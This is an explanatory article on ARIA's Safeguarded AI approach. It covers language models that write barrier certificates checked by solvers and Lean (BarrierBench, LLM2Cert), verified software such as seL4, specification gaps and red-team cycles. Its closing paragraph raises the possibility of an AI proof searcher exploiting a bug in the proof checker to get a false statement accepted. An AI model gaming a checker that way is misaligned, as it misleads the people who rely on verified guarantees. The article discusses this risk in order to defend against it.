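Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. The programme is betting instead on neural certificates, such as the neural barriers described earlier. An AI system does the hard work of finding a certificate, and a small, trusted program checks it. The AI system needs to be good at searching but does not need to be trustworthy, because a sound checker rejects any false certificate.

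Ammann writes that the validity of such a certificate can be "checked far more cheaply than it can be found". That is true of the fuel store, where someone had to think of (2/3)ˣ but anyone can check it. For neural barriers, the evidence so far suggests the opposite, since verification has been the main bottleneck. The checking program can be short, but it still has to work through every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows quickly as variables are added.

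A better search might find a shorter proof, but complexity theory suggests that sometimes none exists. A single input can show that a ReLU network violates a property, but proving that no such input exists can take much more. If every true statement of this second kind had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This limit on proof length applies to worst-case networks, however, and AI systems could learn to produce certificates that are unusually easy to check.

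### Language models that write barriers

A language model can be used to get such certificates by having it write the barrier as a short formula. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. With a supporting framework, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

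The framework first looks up a similar system it has already solved and shows the model that system's barrier. It tests the model's proposal on 5,000 sampled states, sends it to an automatic solver if it passes, and returns any violations to the model. The model can revise each proposal up to four times and start over up to five times. Of the 90 barriers Claude found this way, 49 passed on the first attempt.

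Some of these problems are easier than their number of variables suggests. In one example with four variables, each variable has its own control of unlimited size, so the controller can push the system back towards the centre, and a ball of radius 2 is a valid safe set. The driver of the car, who can only brake, cannot do this. The ten unsolved systems combined trigonometric and exponential terms in complicated ways. Taheri and colleagues report that the solvers often ran out of time as the dimension and nonlinearity increased, so checking was part of the difficulty even for formulas.

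A successor appeared in October 2026. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, added Lean, a proof assistant in which an AI system can write a mathematical argument and a small kernel checks every step. One of their examples has two variables. The starting states lie within 0.6 of the origin, and the failure states lie within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the barrier

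h = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

whose safe set is a disc of radius 1. Automatic solvers confirmed that the controls stayed within their limits and that the disc contained every starting state and no failure state. They also had to confirm that h increases everywhere on the edge of the disc. This condition included the cosine of x₁, and after 30 seconds the only suitable solver had not settled it.

The language model then wrote a proof. On the edge, where x₁² + x₂² = 1, the controller adds at least 1 to the rate at which h changes. The interaction between the variables subtracts at most 0.7, and the cosine term subtracts nothing, so h rises at a rate of at least 0.3. Lean rejected two drafts because of technical mistakes and accepted the third. The argument covers the whole edge without dividing it into regions. Similar arguments can work in many dimensions when the barrier is simple enough.

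The new benchmark has 105 problems about stability and safety. Eighty come from earlier publications. The researchers created the rest by extending some of those or building new systems. The table shows how many problems each version of the method certified.

| Version | From publications (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
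| Solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first version did better than either of the next two because it could use both kinds of checker. The full method also solved eight of the ten systems that the BarrierBench framework had failed to solve. Of 51 problems that at least one of five older tools could attempt, it certified 40. The older tools together certified 19, and only 11 of those certificates passed a stricter check.

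Of 26 Lean proofs that failed at first, the language model repaired 21 when error messages identified the fault and its location, but only one when they reported just that the proof had failed. The full run on all 105 problems took two and a half hours.

Only 25 of the problems have five or more state variables, and 18 of these are among the extended and new problems. The success rate was 60 per cent on the extended and new problems, compared with 83 per cent on those from publications. The extended and new problems also have tighter limits on the controls and stronger interactions, so the number of variables may not be the main cause of the lower rate. Cao and colleagues accept any safe set they can prove and do not try to make it large. A controller that had to keep the system inside a very small set might be safe but of little use.

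Other groups are pursuing the same idea. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) trained a language model specifically to write barrier formulas. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the LLM2Cert study, leads ARIA's project on certifying AI agents.

### Measurements and choices

All of these benchmarks supply the equations and the failure set. In practice someone has to produce both, and AI helps with only part of the job. A language model can extract figures from spreadsheets and drawings, or turn a scientific paper into equations, as the 2024 thesis proposed, but it cannot find out how often deliveries are late if nobody has recorded it. For one of ARIA's earlier projects, on the supply of medicines, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models.

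If the system is poorly understood, the number of measurements required can be as much of an obstacle as the number of regions in a proof. An AI system might suggest that only two of twelve variables matter, which would greatly reduce the number of measurements, but this would require evidence that the other ten variables do not matter.

The specification also involves choices that no proof can settle, such as how much risk to accept in return for cheaper electricity and who should decide. ARIA funds social scientists to study how affected groups could make such decisions together. Ammann writes that, as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will need to audit these parts most carefully, and some of the new tools are meant to help them find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

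### What remains after a proof succeeds

Engineers have been proving properties of software for decades, and their experience suggests what to expect here. A large number of states does not by itself prevent a proof. A program with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, far more than any grid in this field has cells. Verifiers avoid listing them by using invariants, the software counterpart of barrier certificates. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out failure. Because people write programs in small parts, an invariant often needs to involve only a few variables at a time.

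The best-known example is seL4, a verified operating-system core that keeps programs on a computer from interfering with each other. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles and had professional attackers try to break in. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

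Formal verification took a lot of labour. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published on 20 May, puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has quickly changed this. In October, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely tested software libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they do not assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

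Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still need to check what they prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an exercise in which an Anthropic engineer had a Claude model translate a software toolkit into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not show that the code is correct. A checked proof covers only the model and specification the AI wrote, and either could differ from the actual code or from what its users need.

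Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such differences in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, each with a machine-checked proof, in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a result. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which caused servers to crash or return wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or other software, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. A testing tool aimed at these parts could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

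These bugs are the software equivalents of model error and the specification gap. The proofs assumed, for example, that the surrounding code would behave in a certain way. The study shows that testers should check such assumptions, and the specifications themselves, after verification. It is not evidence that verification was wasted, since the verified protocols were the hardest part to get right and had no known faults.

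ARIA has built this lesson into its £20 million cybersecurity call. Three to six "blue teams" are to build important software components and prove their security properties in eight-week cycles. They build for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks the results for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what happened and choosing the next target. ARIA's stated reason is that the specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may leave out real attacks, and assumptions about the surrounding system may fail. Work was due to begin in September 2026. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA says it will announce the chosen teams "in the coming months". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October 2026 as the deadline for a further round.

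One suggested target is a program that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other. The team would prove that only authorised devices can ever learn about or reach a protected machine, even while the network adds devices, changes keys or withdraws permission. The proof would assume that the encrypted connections work and that the service identifying each device is right, so even a successful proof would not rule out every intrusion. For example, if a criminal persuades an employee to register a stolen laptop, the program will let the laptop in.

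ARIA's category of "pure cyber" excludes tricks of this kind, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs about code would therefore not prevent most of this cost, but other defences could then concentrate on fewer kinds of attack.

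The approach also assumes that the proof checker is correct. People who wrote proofs by hand had little reason to exploit a bug in the checker. An AI system that searches millions of possible proofs, and whose only goal is to get one accepted, may stumble on such a bug and use it to "prove" a false statement. ARIA therefore wants the blue teams to verify the proof checkers, along with other software.
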